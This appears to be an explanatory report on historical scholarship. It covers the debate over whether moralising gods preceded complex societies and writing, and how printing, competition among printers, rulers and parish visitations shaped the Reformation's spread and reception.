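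Hawaii shows how large the error can be. Archaeologists know a good deal about the islands' population before Europeans arrived in 1778, but Hawaiians had no writing, so the databank dated moralising gods there to the arrival of Europeans who could write about them. Yet belief in such gods is common across the Pacific, and Whitehouse and colleagues themselves describe strong moral norms in Hawaii, with clear means of enforcement, before European contact.

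Even in Mesopotamia, where writing is very old, written records can come later than what they describe. The sun god Shamash appears in images from about 2750 BCE but in writing only from about 2250 BCE. The images show that people worshipped Shamash, but not that they expected the god to punish cheats, so they are better evidence of a delay in recording gods than in recording morals.

The bias affects evidence of rituals less than evidence of beliefs. Archaeologists can infer rituals and priesthoods from buildings and objects, whereas a belief about what a god disapproves of usually leaves no trace until somebody writes it down. The 2019 letter reported that regular, standardised rituals came on average 1,100 years before moralising gods, and part of that gap may reflect this difference.

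### Moving the dates

To see how much the dates mattered, Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance of moralising gods one century earlier, the smallest step the data allowed, and reran the original test. The result reversed, with complexity now rising almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before.

One century made such a difference because complexity rose by 39 percent on average in the century just before the first record of moralising gods, against about 7 percent in a typical earlier century. Dating the gods' appearance a century earlier put the jump after the gods. In some regions the jump came from conquest. The databank listed the Deccan, in India, as having 20,000 people in 400 BCE, with no writing and no moralising gods. For 300 BCE it listed 18 million people, with both, and for 200 BCE it listed 20,000 again, with neither. An empire had briefly ruled the region,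 and the databank had assigned the empire's figures to the Deccan.

Patrick Savage, who co-wrote the letter, had already objected to the test in 2019 in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*. Savage pointed out that in six of the twelve regions, moralising gods had arrived from complex neighbours, by conquest or other contact, at known dates. Moving those dates back a century would put Buddhism in Japan before anyone had brought it there. Of the remaining six regions, none changed direction when the dates moved by 100 years, and one did at 200.

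The table compares the two sides' results. "Before" means that complexity grew faster before the gods appeared, as the 2019 letter found.

| First appearance moved back by | All 12 regions together (Beheim and colleagues) | Six regions without conquest or mission, together (Beheim and colleagues) | The same six, number that reversed (Savage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | Before | Before | 0 |
| 100 years | After | Before, but weaker | 0 |
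| 300 years | After | After | 2 |
| 500 years | Not reported | Not reported | 3 |

Savage was right that the one-century reversal depended on the conquered and converted regions. But Savage thought an error of 500 years was unlikely, and an error that large is plausible for beliefs that people held before they could write. The argument about Japan covers only Buddhism, which certainly arrived from abroad. The databank had no information on whether the Japanese already had moralising gods of their own.

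Beheim and colleagues also tried to estimate when belief in the gods began. They dropped the unknown cases, fitted a model to the rest, and used it to predict whether the belief was present in the centuries with missing data. On average, the model dated the belief to about 958 years before its first record, with a standard error of 210 years.

That figure deserves caution because the model was fitted to 311 known cases, 299 of which had moralising gods, so it predicts such gods nearly everywhere. It also assumes that, at a given level of complexity, societies with moralising gods were no more likely to leave a record than societies without them. This seems doubtful, since a scribe has more reason to mention a god who punishes liars than to note that no such god exists. The 2019 letter assumed the opposite, that every such belief left a record. The truth probably lies between these assumptions,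 which would put the figure between zero and 958 years.

### The retraction and the second analysis

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the letter in July 2021. By then the critics had also become more careful. The first version of their reply (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues 2019) was titled *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies*. The published title claims only that the treatment of missing data determines the answer. That conclusion is better supported, though the article still reports the reversal.

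Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The critics included Norenzayan, whose hypothesis the letter had rejected, and six of them declared that they worked on a rival database of religious history. The team behind the letter was defending a databank it had built.

The argument continued after the retraction in a special feature of the journal *Religion, Brain & Behavior*. Turchin, a co-author of the letter, described it as including a new main article by the team, six commentaries, a response and a final article on the history of the controversy. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2021) corrected the handling of missing data, used a larger database and adopted a more direct statistical test of cause. They again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising gods, and that the gods did not contribute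 to them. *Big Gods and big science*, the team's response to the commentaries, identifies intense warfare and productive agriculture as major drivers of both large societies and moralising religion. On this account, large societies and moralising religion go together because they share causes, and neither produced the other.

The new analysis addresses the complaint about the code and deserves more weight than the retracted letter, but it can't recover beliefs that nobody recorded. It also concerns the growth of societies more than the effect of writing. The 2019 complexity score included record-keeping and texts, so a link between that score and moralising gods could not separate writing from other features of large societies.

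### The explanation from affluence

Another explanation does not involve writing. In 2015 the cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard and colleagues argued that rising wealth caused the Axial Age. People who live close to hunger have good reason to take what they can get now. In this account, elites in a few regions of Eurasia became richer than anyone before them, so they could plan for the long term, and they came to value self-discipline, cooperation and restraint. Religions that praised these virtues then found an audience.

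Rising wealth would explain why similar teachings appeared in regions that had little contact with each other, the puzzle that interested Jaspers. It would also explain why the teachings appeared long after writing did, since the delay would depend on when a region became rich. But Whitehouse and colleagues objected that moralising gods appeared in Egypt, Mesopotamia and Anatolia by about 1500 BCE, well before the supposed surge in wealth. They also noted that Baumard's team had called its own measures "very crude".

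The early gods are less damaging to Baumard's argument than the letter made them seem. Baumard was trying to explain religions of self-denial, such as Buddhism, whereas an Egyptian could expect divine punishment for breaking an agreement without having to give up wine or wealth. The later finding that productive agriculture helped drive moralising religion is also compatible with prosperity playing some role, though a region can produce a lot of food while most of its people are poor.

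Wealth makes it harder to tell whether writing changed morality. A richer society can feed more scribes, and its wealth may also change its values, so more writing and new values can appear together even if the writing didn't cause the change. A richer society also leaves more texts, so values it shares with its poorer ancestors can look new.

### What can still be said about writing's lag

A belief must have begun by the time it was first recorded, so its lag behind the invention of writing can be no longer than the time from writing to that record. The 2019 letter dated the first Egyptian evidence for supernatural enforcement of *maat* to about 2800 BCE. Egyptians were writing by about 3000 BCE, so the lag there was at most about two centuries. In Mesopotamia, where the first evidence dates from about 2200 BCE, it was at most about eight centuries. Both lags are far shorter than the 2,500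 years from writing to the middle of the Axial Age, because they measure the arrival of a simpler belief.

Belief in moralising gods may also have come before writing. In regions where writing came before the first record of these gods, it came 400 years earlier on average. If the belief began 958 years before it was recorded, it would have begun more than five centuries before writing. The two averages do not cover exactly the same regions, and 958 years is probably too high, but a correction of half that size would still place the belief before writing.

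Societies without writing offer a better check, because outsiders described many of them. Beheim and colleagues cite a review of 18 hunter-gatherer societies, all of which believed that supernatural beings punished at least one kind of antisocial behaviour. Of 74 politically simple societies in the Austronesian family, which stretches from Madagascar to Easter Island, 27 had moralising gods. Contact with missionaries may have influenced some of these accounts, while other missionaries were too contemptuous of local religion to notice its moral ideas. Even allowing for both errors, people do not seem to need writing to believe that gods care about right and wrong.

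This rules out only the strongest claim for writing, that moral religion could not exist without it. Writing may still have helped spread particular teachings. The dates for these are firmer, because the sages and the rulers who adopted their teachings lived in or near the period of written records. About two centuries passed between the Buddha and Ashoka, and about five between Confucius and the wide acceptance of his teachings in China. These are the most reliable lags in the ancient evidence, but they measure how long a teaching took to win over a state, and an emperor's inscriptions are poor evidence of what farmers believed.

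## Printing and the spread of the Reformation, 1450 to 1600

Town councils and princes recorded their religious decisions, so historians can date the official spread of Protestantism far more closely than the spread of belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. They disagree about why Protestantism spread when it did. Printers had worked in Germany for more than sixty years before Luther's theses, and the Church had been one of their best customers.

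### What the presses printed before 1517

Gutenberg's circle held a monopoly on printing for about a decade. Printers then spread the craft as they moved from town to town in search of buyers. Many were former priests or university teachers. They tried the large commercial centres first and then the university towns. By 1500, according to Rubin, 60 of the 100 largest cities in Europe had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years.

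Surviving books show how fast printing grew in the German-speaking lands. In the 1450s and 1460s, eight towns printed 176 editions that still survive, more than half of them in Mainz. In the 1490s, the ten busiest towns printed nearly 4,000 that still survive, over 1,000 of them in Leipzig.

Book production had been growing long before Gutenberg. *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates that the output of manuscripts and printed books in Western Europe grew by an average of about one percent a year from the sixth century to the eighteenth, enough to double roughly every seventy years. Buringh and van Zanden think lower prices and higher literacy probably explain the rise after the middle of the fifteenth century, and both changes were gradual. The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold estimate in LSE Business Review that book prices fell by 2.4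 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg. At a steady rate, a book in 1517 would have cost about a fifth of its price in 1450. Part of the delay between Gutenberg and the Reformation was therefore the time it took for print to become cheap.

Before the Reformation, the Church was a natural customer for printers. It ordered ordinances, papal bulls and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Churches that had lost their service books in wars wanted new ones, and some monasteries took in printers. Indulgences, which remitted the punishment for sins, usually in return for a payment, were especially well suited to printing because every buyer needed the same certificate with a different name on it. Luther wrote his theses against a campaign to sell indulgences, so printing may have helped to expand the practice that provoked him. Estimates of the religious share of early printing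 vary. Rubin describes most of the books as religious, while *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2019) gives a figure of 45 percent.

Most of these books were in Latin, which few people could read. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, found that only a third of the works printed in the Empire in the decade before 1517 were in the vernacular. More people could read German than Latin, so printers had a reason to use it. But German had no standard written form, and writers and printers had little reason to do the work of creating one that everyone else could use for free. The Church and the princes also benefited from keeping religion, law and administration in Latin.

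Printers already knew how to carry on a public controversy before Luther. Edwards (1994), in *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther*, points out that they had produced pamphlets to rally Germans behind Emperor Maximilian's policies. They had also profited from the Reuchlin affair, in which humanist scholars fought churchmen, mainly Dominican friars, who wanted to seize and destroy Jewish books. But there had not yet been a quarrel that large numbers of German readers cared about enough to pay to read about it.

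### The Hussites, who had no press

Reformers had attacked the Church's wealth and privileges for centuries before Luther. His closest parallel is Jan Hus, a Prague preacher who condemned the sale of indulgences, wanted the Church to return to its biblical origins and thought the laity equal to the clergy. The Church had Hus burned at the stake in 1415, about thirty-five years before Gutenberg's first printing. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016), in *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, conclude from such movements that some demand for reform had existed for at least two centuries. Because discontent with the Church was not new, it cannot explain the Reformation by itself, and researchers have looked for what allowed reformers to succeed this time.

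Boerner and colleagues suggest that the Hussites failed partly because, without the printing press, they could not spread their propaganda before the Church reacted, whereas Luther's followers could. The comparison is useful because the two movements had similar messages but different media, though much else had also changed between 1415 and 1517. Luther had a powerful protector in Frederick the Wise, the ruler of Saxony, who refused to send him to Rome and insisted on a hearing before the imperial diet. The Ottoman advance into Central Europe also pushed the pope and Emperor Charles V into concessions. And Hussite preachers often spoke in Czech, which few of their German neighbours understood.

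The Hussites partly succeeded. Their armies beat back several crusades, and an agreement of 1436 allowed lay Bohemians to receive the wine as well as the bread at communion, which the Church refused to lay people elsewhere. A reform movement could evidently take hold in one country through preaching and handwritten texts, but this one did not spread far beyond Bohemia. The case is therefore better evidence that print helped reform spread than that reform could not survive without it.

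### Luther's pamphlets

The effect of a ban in Leipzig shows how strong the demand for Luther was. Leipzig had led all other towns in publishing Luther until its duke, George the Bearded, a firm Catholic, banned the works of Luther and his supporters, then called Evangelicals. In 1524 the city council told George that the printers were about to lose "house, home, and all their livelihood". The council explained that they had plenty of Catholic treatises but could not even give them away.

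Hans-Joachim Köhler, who directed a project to collect the surviving pamphlets, estimated that printers in the German-speaking lands issued about 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530. Nearly three-quarters appeared from 1520 to 1526, and Edwards conservatively estimates the output of those years at more than 6.6 million copies. By 1524 annual production was more than forty times what it had been in 1517. Luther wrote about a fifth of all the pamphlets. Between 1518 and 1525, printers issued substantially more works in German by Luther than by the seventeen other major Evangelical authors combined.

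The table, from figures compiled by Edwards, leaves out Luther's translations of the Bible.

| Year | New works by Luther in German | All printings in German, with reprints | All printings in Latin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1517 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1518 | 6 | 41 | 46 |
| 1519 | 14 | 107 | 63 |
| 1520 | 15 | 235 | 40 |
| 1521 | 20 | 136 | 38 |
| 1522 | 39 | 235 | 13 |
| 1523 | 45 | 346 | 44 |
| 1524 | 30 | 210 | 22 |

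Luther switched from Latin to German within three years. This was a choice, since the same presses could print either language. The table also shows that his pamphlets spread through reprinting. In 1520 he published fifteen new works in German, and printers issued these and his earlier works 235 times. Carting paper overland was expensive, printing was fairly cheap and there was no copyright, so when people in Strasbourg wanted a pamphlet from Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer usually bought or borrowed one copy and printed a new edition from it.

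More than half of the pamphlets Köhler's project identified had fewer than sixteen pages, and most had no illustration beyond the title page. A printer could produce one between larger jobs, and a pedlar could hide a stack of them under his coat. A pamphlet of average length, about 32 pages, probably cost eight pennies, a third of a journeyman's daily wage or the price of a hen. An artisan who wanted one badly enough could afford it.

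During Luther's lifetime, printers in the German-speaking lands issued nearly five times as many German works by him as by all his Catholic opponents combined. This was partly because Catholic writers were poorly organised and wrote much of their propaganda in Latin. They also thought it wrong to argue about doctrine in front of the common people, and replying in German invited those people to judge the argument. Edwards concludes that print itself favoured Luther's side. This seems right for the 1520s, though it depended on what Luther was arguing, since cheap print helps a writer defending the common reader's right to judge scripture more than one defending the pope.

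Many early readers first knew Luther as a pastor rather than a rebel. In 1518, only 9 of the 41 printings of his works in German were attacks on Catholics. Edwards found that the first of Luther's publications on sale in Strasbourg, a city of about 20,000 people, were mostly pastoral and devotional. His attacks on the papacy arrived there in the autumn of 1520, when readers already knew him as an earnest pastor concerned for lay people's souls. If he had begun with the attacks, some of those readers might never have trusted him.

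Printers lost money when they misjudged demand, so a tenth reprint of a pamphlet shows that the first nine had sold. Sales are evidence of interest rather than agreement, though, since a priest might buy a pamphlet to refute it.

The Reformation also changed printing. Binzel and colleagues compared cities in the Empire that later became Protestant with cities that stayed Catholic. Before 1517, the two groups printed similar amounts of religious work in the vernacular. In the following decade, vernacular religious output in the Protestant cities rose by 50 percent relative to the Catholic ones, while Latin output did not diverge in this way. Catholic cities followed later, especially those near a Protestant city. *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, by Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, finds that the vernacular share of titles across Europe rose from around 30 percent in 1500 to almost 60 percent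 in 1600. The mass press in German was therefore partly a product of the Reformation and was not fully in place during the sixty years before it.

### Preachers, pedlars and pictures

The main objection to treating the Reformation as an effect of print is that most Germans of the 1520s could not read. The social historian Robert Scribner made this objection forcefully, and Rubin lists his 1989 essay on oral culture among the works that argue against a causal link between the press and the Reformation. Historians who take this view give more weight to sermons, conversation and pictures.

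Print could reach even people who did not read. Printers sold broadsheets, which were single sheets with a large picture and a short text. Many of the pictures mocked the pope in ways anyone could understand. A pedlar would call out the title to attract buyers, and somebody in the crowd could usually read the rest aloud. Authors also wrote pamphlets for readers to perform in public. The most important route was probably preaching. In most towns, a small group of educated priests and scholars introduced the new ideas, and most of them already held Church posts that gave them a congregation to address every week.

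Edwards argues that these routes, including sermons, began with print. A few hundred students heard Luther lecture at Wittenberg and a handful ate at his table, but hardly any of the preachers and officials who took up his cause elsewhere had met him. They learned what he thought from pamphlets, or from someone who had read them.

Scribner's own findings weaken the objection that few Germans could read. As Becker and colleagues quote him, "there was no mass support for the Reformation, per se", and the important people were leaders and militants. Edwards likewise thinks that most of the population were at best spectators. If a few thousand committed people decided the outcome, low literacy among everyone else matters much less, because those people could read. Low literacy is still a strong objection to the claim that pamphlets converted the German population, but a weak one to the claim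 that they recruited and coordinated the people who changed the towns' laws.

Luther's ideas changed as they spread, because readers fitted his words to their own lives. A peasant and a wealthy townsman could draw different conclusions about Christian freedom from the same page, and the moral values people took from his pamphlets were not always the ones he intended. Luther tried to guide readers with prefaces and marginal notes in his German New Testament of 1522. In 1524 a former ally, Andreas Karlstadt, attacked him in print over the meaning of the Lord's Supper, and after the Peasants' War of 1525 Catholic writers blamed him for a revolt he had condemned.

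### Rubin's 756 cities

Stories about pamphlets cannot show what would have happened without them. The nearest thing to a test is Rubin's comparison of 756 cities in Central and Western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500. By 1600, 30 percent of the cities with a press were Protestant, against 35 percent of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The table compares estimates adjusted for other differences between the cities with estimates that also use distance from Mainz as an instrument. Both sets adjust for distance from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement.

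| | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 756 cities that were Protestant | 11% | 29% | 34% |
| Cities that the adjusted estimates could use | 200 | 361 | 316 |
| Effect of a press, adjusted comparison (percentage points) | 0.1 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz (percentage points) | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |
| Approximate 95% range for the Mainz estimate | 33 to 71 | 19 to 68 | 1 to 56 |

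The ranges are based on the standard errors that Rubin reports. The estimates that use Mainz fall over the century. Rubin attributes the decline to the spread of presses to other towns, the growing role of politics and the Catholic revival. This fits the view that early printing gave the movement a quick start and rulers then decided how far it spread.

Fewer than 756 cities are usable, because comparing cities cannot show whether a press made a difference in places where every city had the same religion. This excludes England, Scandinavia, Italy, Spain and Portugal, so the results come mostly from the Holy Roman Empire.

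Rubin's study, published in 2014, reports that cities with a press were "at minimum" 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. That figure is more doubtful than "at minimum" suggests. In the 2012 draft, 28.7 points was the central estimate for 1600, with a range that ran almost down to zero. A standard test for that year also found no clear sign that the ordinary adjusted comparison was biased, so the 11-point estimate from that comparison may be closer to the truth. When Rubin tried a different statistical model, the estimate for 1600 turned negative, though not reliably so.

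For 1530 the two methods give estimates of 0.1 and 52.1 points. Rubin attributes the gap to the Church's strength in many of the towns printers chose, which held back reform and hid the effect of printing. This is plausible, since cities with bishops were less likely to turn Protestant, but a flawed instrument could also produce a gap this large.

Distance from Mainz predicts which cities had presses only moderately well. Other things being equal, a city twice as far from Mainz was about 13 percentage points less likely to have a press. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was between 11 and 14.5, and researchers often treat values below 10 as weak. The link was strongest for small towns, because printers went to large ones regardless of distance. The estimates may therefore apply more to small towns near the Rhine than to Augsburg or Cologne.

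Distance from Mainz may also have affected reform through politics. Mainz lay in the west of the Empire, which was divided among many free cities and small territories. Becker and colleagues argue that such division made it harder for the Church to protect its monopoly. If political division decreased with distance from Mainz, using distance as an instrument would attribute some of the effect of division to the press. Rubin adjusts for whether a city was free, who ruled it and its region of the Empire, which removes the most obvious differences but perhaps not all of them. Becker and colleagues, who include Rubin, suggest that economists should pay more attention to historical context when they choose and defend instruments.

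Boerner and colleagues used the same instrument and asked whether printing had followed an older technology, the public mechanical clock. Clockmakers and early printers often came from the same metalworking trades. Towns with clocks were about 16 percentage points more likely to have a press, which suggests that local technical skill helped printing to spread. That skill could also have encouraged the Reformation directly, but they found no clear direct link between clocks and either Lutheranism or Calvinism, the branch of Protestantism founded by John Calvin. They estimated that a press made a town 29 percentage points more likely to be Lutheran by 1530, and 67 points more likely to be Calvinist by 1600. The earlier study also found a positive effect for 1530, but its estimate was much larger, at 52 points, perhaps partly because the newer figure leaves out towns that followed Zwingli.

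### Competition among printers

Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* uses data on printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600 to study how many firms competed in each city, which distinguishes cities with one printer from those with several. Guilds, the associations that controlled most trades, did not regulate printing, so firms could enter freely. But presses were expensive to set up and books were expensive to transport, so many cities had only one printer. When another firm entered a city's market, prices there fell by 25 percent.

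Printers who could not make money by competing on price looked for something different to sell, and after 1517 religious controversy was the obvious choice. The two economists measured content by classing the period's long, descriptive book titles as more Protestant or more Catholic according to their wording. Protestant ideas spread most in cities where several printers had been competing just before 1517. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and poor relief.

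A lively, argumentative town might attract several printers and also welcome Luther, so its character could explain both. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at what happened after a printer died, because a death changes the number of firms for reasons unrelated to the town's religious mood. The relationships between competition and the Reformation still held. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of towns, but a death also removes the printer's own convictions from the market, so it may change what a town printed for reasons other than competition.

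This result helps explain the sixty-year delay. If competition pushed printers towards new and risky material, it is better to count from when a town had several rival firms than from when its first press arrived. This explanation has limits. Cologne was a leading printing centre but stayed Catholic, because its university was openly hostile to the reformers.

### What the lords decided

Leipzig had printers, readers and a proven demand for Luther's writings, but it was still officially Catholic in 1530 because its duke was. In *Adopting a New Religion* (2011), the economist Davide Cantoni argues that the Reformation's spread across German territories depended more on rulers' calculations than on the supply of preachers or information. Territories near Wittenberg tended to convert earlier. Preachers and knowledge of the new faith may have reached them first, but Cantoni prefers the explanation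 that princes waited until converting was safer. For much of the century nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate Protestants, and a lord took less of a risk if a strong neighbour had already converted.

The pattern fits Cantoni's explanation but does not rule out the other, since new ideas and political safety may both have spread outward from Saxony. Rubin also found that both the press and distance from Wittenberg mattered, the latter a great deal. The two explanations may apply to different periods. Pamphlet production peaked in 1524, when few places had changed their religion. Among the German-speaking cities in Rubin's data, 33 percent were Protestant in 1530 and 71 percent in 1600, so more than half of the increase came after the wave of pamphlets had passed. The pamphlets can explain the early enthusiasm in the free cities, where councils and guilds debated the change, whereas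 later a prince could make the decision himself.

Other researchers have found local causes unrelated to printers or princes. Becker and colleagues report that large cities with more saints' shrines were less likely to adopt the Reformation, presumably because more of their residents had a stake in the old religion. They also describe evidence that the movement spread through personal ties, for example through students who brought home the views of their universities.

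### Eisenstein and Johns on whether print itself changes people

Historians argued about the power of print long before economists had data to test it. Elizabeth Eisenstein made the strongest case for it in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that print changed European thought because it produced many near-identical copies, spread them widely and preserved texts that copying by hand would have corrupted. Scholars in distant cities could compare the same page, and a printer could correct an error in the next edition. On the Reformation, she suggested in a passage that Rubin quotes that printed works led people to side quietly with causes that nobody in their own parish promoted.

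Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), a study centred on the book trade in early modern England, that printing did not in itself make books reliable. Early printed books were full of errors, rival printers pirated them, and readers often had good reason to doubt that a book contained what its author had written. People made print trustworthy over a long period by building reputations, enforcing trade rules and learning which booksellers to believe. The two historians debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002.

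The history of Luther's pamphlets gives some support to both Eisenstein and Johns. His words quickly appeared in dozens of towns, as one would expect from Eisenstein's account, but he could not always control what printers issued under his name. Readers trusted the pamphlets largely because they had come to trust Luther, which is closer to Johns's view. The disagreement probably matters less than it seems for the spread of the Reformation. Rubin notes that his own argument needs only the speed of copying, and a pamphlet full of misprints could still help remove a bishop from power.

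If Eisenstein is right, the effects of print come from the press, and it makes sense to measure the lag from the press's arrival. If Johns is right, part of any lag is the time people need to decide how much to trust a new medium. That time depends on printers, courts and readers, so it could be short in one country and long in another.

### How far Germany was typical

Most of this evidence comes from the German-speaking lands in the 1520s. In *The Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall (2004) accept that print played a crucial part there, but warn against assuming the same elsewhere. They surveyed publishing across Europe and found that the organisation of book production varied widely by region, in ways that helped or hindered the printing of controversial works. France, which they studied closely, differed from the German pattern in almost every respect. They concluded that historians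 should question the idea of a natural affinity between print and Protestantism.

In France, England and the Low Countries, governments largely determined whether and when Protestantism became the official religion after printing arrived. Paris had a press by 1470, but Calvinist churches spread rapidly in the west and south of France only in the 1550s, some eighty years later, and the crown suppressed them violently. In England, Henry VIII broke with Rome in the 1530s for largely political reasons, more than half a century after William Caxton set up the country's first press. In the Low Countries, the Habsburg authorities burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and the northern provinces became Protestant only during a revolt against Spanish rule. Even among the countries that eventually changed, the lag from the first presses to official Protestantism varied by decades.

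## How long ordinary believers took to change

Many Germans became legally Protestant only because their prince had chosen for them. Scribner called them "involuntary Protestants". Luther had already written in 1523 that rulers could make people obey "with the mouth and the hand" but could not compel the heart.

In *Reformation and the Culture of Persuasion*, Pettegree distinguishes four levels of personal commitment: knowing about the new teaching, identifying with it, understanding its doctrines, and acting on its behalf. In the first years, people who joined the reformers could lose their friends, their family and sometimes their lives, so joining is good evidence of conviction. Later, people could belong to a Protestant church without choosing to.

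Scribner thought it would be surprising if more than a tenth of the German-speaking population had professed the new faith before 1547, when Emperor Charles V defeated the Protestant princes. Nobody surveyed people's beliefs in the sixteenth century, so this was a judgement, but it can be roughly checked against other figures. *Rural society* (Kümin, 2015) says about 10 to 20 percent of Europeans lived in towns, and a third of the German-speaking cities in Rubin's data were Protestant in 1530. If everyone in those cities had accepted the new faith, they would have made up 3 to 7 percent of the population. But by 1547 whole territories, including Electoral Saxony, Hesse and Württemberg, were officially Lutheran, so formal membership was probably well above a tenth. Scribner's estimate is therefore plausible only as a guess at how many people had chosen the new faith.

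### What the visitors wrote down

The main evidence for what villagers believed comes from visitations, official inspections of parishes. Medieval church law expected bishops or archdeacons to make these visits and ask local representatives about the church building, its money, the priest's diligence and the neighbours' behaviour. Many bishops neglected the duty, and Protestant rulers took it over. Luther's colleague Philip Melanchthon drafted instructions for the new visitors in 1527 and was one of the first to use them. Luther also went on visitations, and in 1529 he complained that villagers did not know the Lord's Prayer, the Creed or the Ten Commandments.

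The Palatinate report of 1556, which German History in Documents and Images prints in translation, is typical in its detail. At Germersheim the visitors found no more than ten men and ten women in church. Very few parishes held catechism classes, which taught children the main points of doctrine by question and answer. Many churches still had their old altarpieces, and people around Bacharach still made pilgrimages to the grave of St Werner. Few people could tell Catholic from Protestant teaching. Many pastors were former Catholic priests who had already changed sides twice, and most earned too little to buy books. Yet the visitors praised the town of Mosbach, where three learned pastors worked well together and people sent their children to catechism. They also found large numbers of Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism, meeting secretly in the woods, so some people who ignored the official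 church evidently had strong convictions of their own.

Much of the material in such files has little to do with belief. The Saxon records in Scribner's *Pastoral Care and the Reformation in Germany* (1991) include quarrels over fees, firewood and the size of the measure used for tithes. In one dispute of the 1560s, villagers reportedly wanted to hire and dismiss their pastor as they did their cowherds and gooseherds. The records also have gaps. Schaefer reports that villages belonging to Strasbourg had yearly visitations around 1600 but only one during the Thirty Years War, in 1624, which leaves less evidence from the period when a slow change might have become visible.

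### Strauss's case for failure

The historian Gerald Strauss used these records to argue that the Reformation had largely failed to change ordinary people. He made the case in a 1975 article and at greater length in *Luther's House of Learning* (1978).

According to Strauss's *Capturing Hearts and Minds in the German Reformation*, the reformers first relied on preaching. After the riots and peasant revolts of the mid-1520s shook their trust in sermons, they turned to schools and the catechism. They took their theory of learning from Aristotle, who held that people become just by repeatedly doing just acts until the habit becomes second nature. Melanchthon's textbook of 1540 taught that repetition could train the memory, the judgement, the conscience and the will. If the theory was right, the programme was virtually certain to succeed within a few decades.

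Strauss tested this prediction against the visitation records. Late in the century, after two or three generations of schooling, they still described ignorance, poor attendance and reliance on magic. Strauss concluded that a hundred years of Protestantism had made little or no difference to most people's religious conscience or to how they lived. He partly blamed the teaching, because pastors told people that good works could not save them and then drilled them in good works. He also thought the church had lost popular support by becoming part of the bureaucracy and allying itself with the dominant social group.

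Strauss judged the reformers by their own ambition to remake people's character, a standard almost any mass movement would fail. Pettegree thinks many Protestants were truly loyal to their church even though they would not have satisfied a strict catechism teacher.

### The replies to Strauss

One objection was that visitors went looking for faults. Kümin accepts that the records have a negative bias. Visitors who wanted higher salaries for pastors or stricter laws had a reason to describe parishes as needing them. But a constant bias would make every report gloomy without hiding improvement from one decade to the next. To explain why the later reports are still gloomy, the critics also have to assume that visitors raised their standards.

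In the villages ruled by the Swiss city of Basel, catechism classes became more frequent over the sixteenth century, according to the notes to Burnett (2000), *Basel's Rural Pastors as Mediators of Confessional and Social Discipline*. After the city's reform of 1529, pastors were supposed to teach the catechism four times a year. An edict of 1543 asked for monthly classes, but pastors apparently ignored it and had forgotten it by the 1550s. In 1587 most were still teaching quarterly. Monthly classes began around 1588, and by 1593 some pastors reported teaching every two weeks. In 1601 one senior pastor complained that his congregation still recited the Ten Commandments, the Creed and the Lord's Prayer in the older wording, whereas Luther had complained in 1529 that people could not recite them at all.

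Results also differed by region. The historian James Kittelson replied to Strauss in 1982 with a much more favourable account of the parishes around Strasbourg. Geoffrey Parker reviewed the Reformation's first century in 1992 and found both success and failure. Bernard Vogler, whom Burnett cites, concluded that most people in the Palatinate between 1555 and 1610 conformed at least outwardly, but warned that this does not show they had adopted Protestant values.

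Lutheran teaching generally took hold better in towns than in villages, because towns had more schools and better-trained pastors. *Singing the Gospel* (Brown 2005) studies Joachimsthal, a silver-mining town in Bohemia where people sang Lutheran hymns at home as well as in church. After the Catholic authorities expelled their pastors, the townspeople kept up Lutheran worship at home for a generation, and eventually emigrated rather than convert. This is far better evidence of conviction than attendance at the only church available. But Joachimsthal was founded just before the Reformation, so its people had few old religious habits to give up.

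Hymns may have reached people whom the catechism did not. Roeber (1999), in *Official and Nonofficial Piety and Ritual in Early Lutheranism*, counts more than 200 Lutheran hymn collections by 1575 and argues that historians who relied on visitations and schooling missed this side of religious life. Strauss himself praised Brown's book and agreed that lay people gladly took up the hymns. But historians disagree about how widely congregations sang. Westermeyer (2006), in a review of Brown, discusses Joseph Herl's view that real congregational singing began about 250 years after the Reformation.

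Some villagers could choose their religion, and their choices help test the idea that country people did not care about it. Gochsheim and Sennfeld in Franconia answered directly to the emperor and turned Lutheran in 1540. In 1592, when a Catholic official wanted to be buried at Gochsheim, the village mayor insisted that the Lutheran pastor conduct the service. Besides its religious motives, the village wanted to keep its Catholic overlord at a distance. Villagers around Lake Lucerne had as much freedom but stayed Catholic. They already appointed many of their own priests, so they had less to gain from reform.

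### England's fast or long Reformation

English historians have also disagreed about the same problem, despite using more statistics. Geoffrey Elton thought England was closer to being a Protestant country than anything else by 1553. Christopher Haigh thought Protestants were still an unpopular minority then. In *The Stripping of the Altars* (1992), Eamon Duffy argued that traditional religion had been thriving and popular until the Crown dismantled it.

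In *Counting sheep, counting shepherds*, Ryrie explains why counting reformers and wills has not settled how long ordinary believers took to change. A register of some 3,000 early English reformers consists mostly of people who got into trouble under the heresy laws, so it misses those who kept quiet. Thousands of wills survive, and from the 1530s fewer and fewer invoked the Virgin Mary and the saints. But scribes usually chose this wording, and many of the people making the wills took little interest in it.

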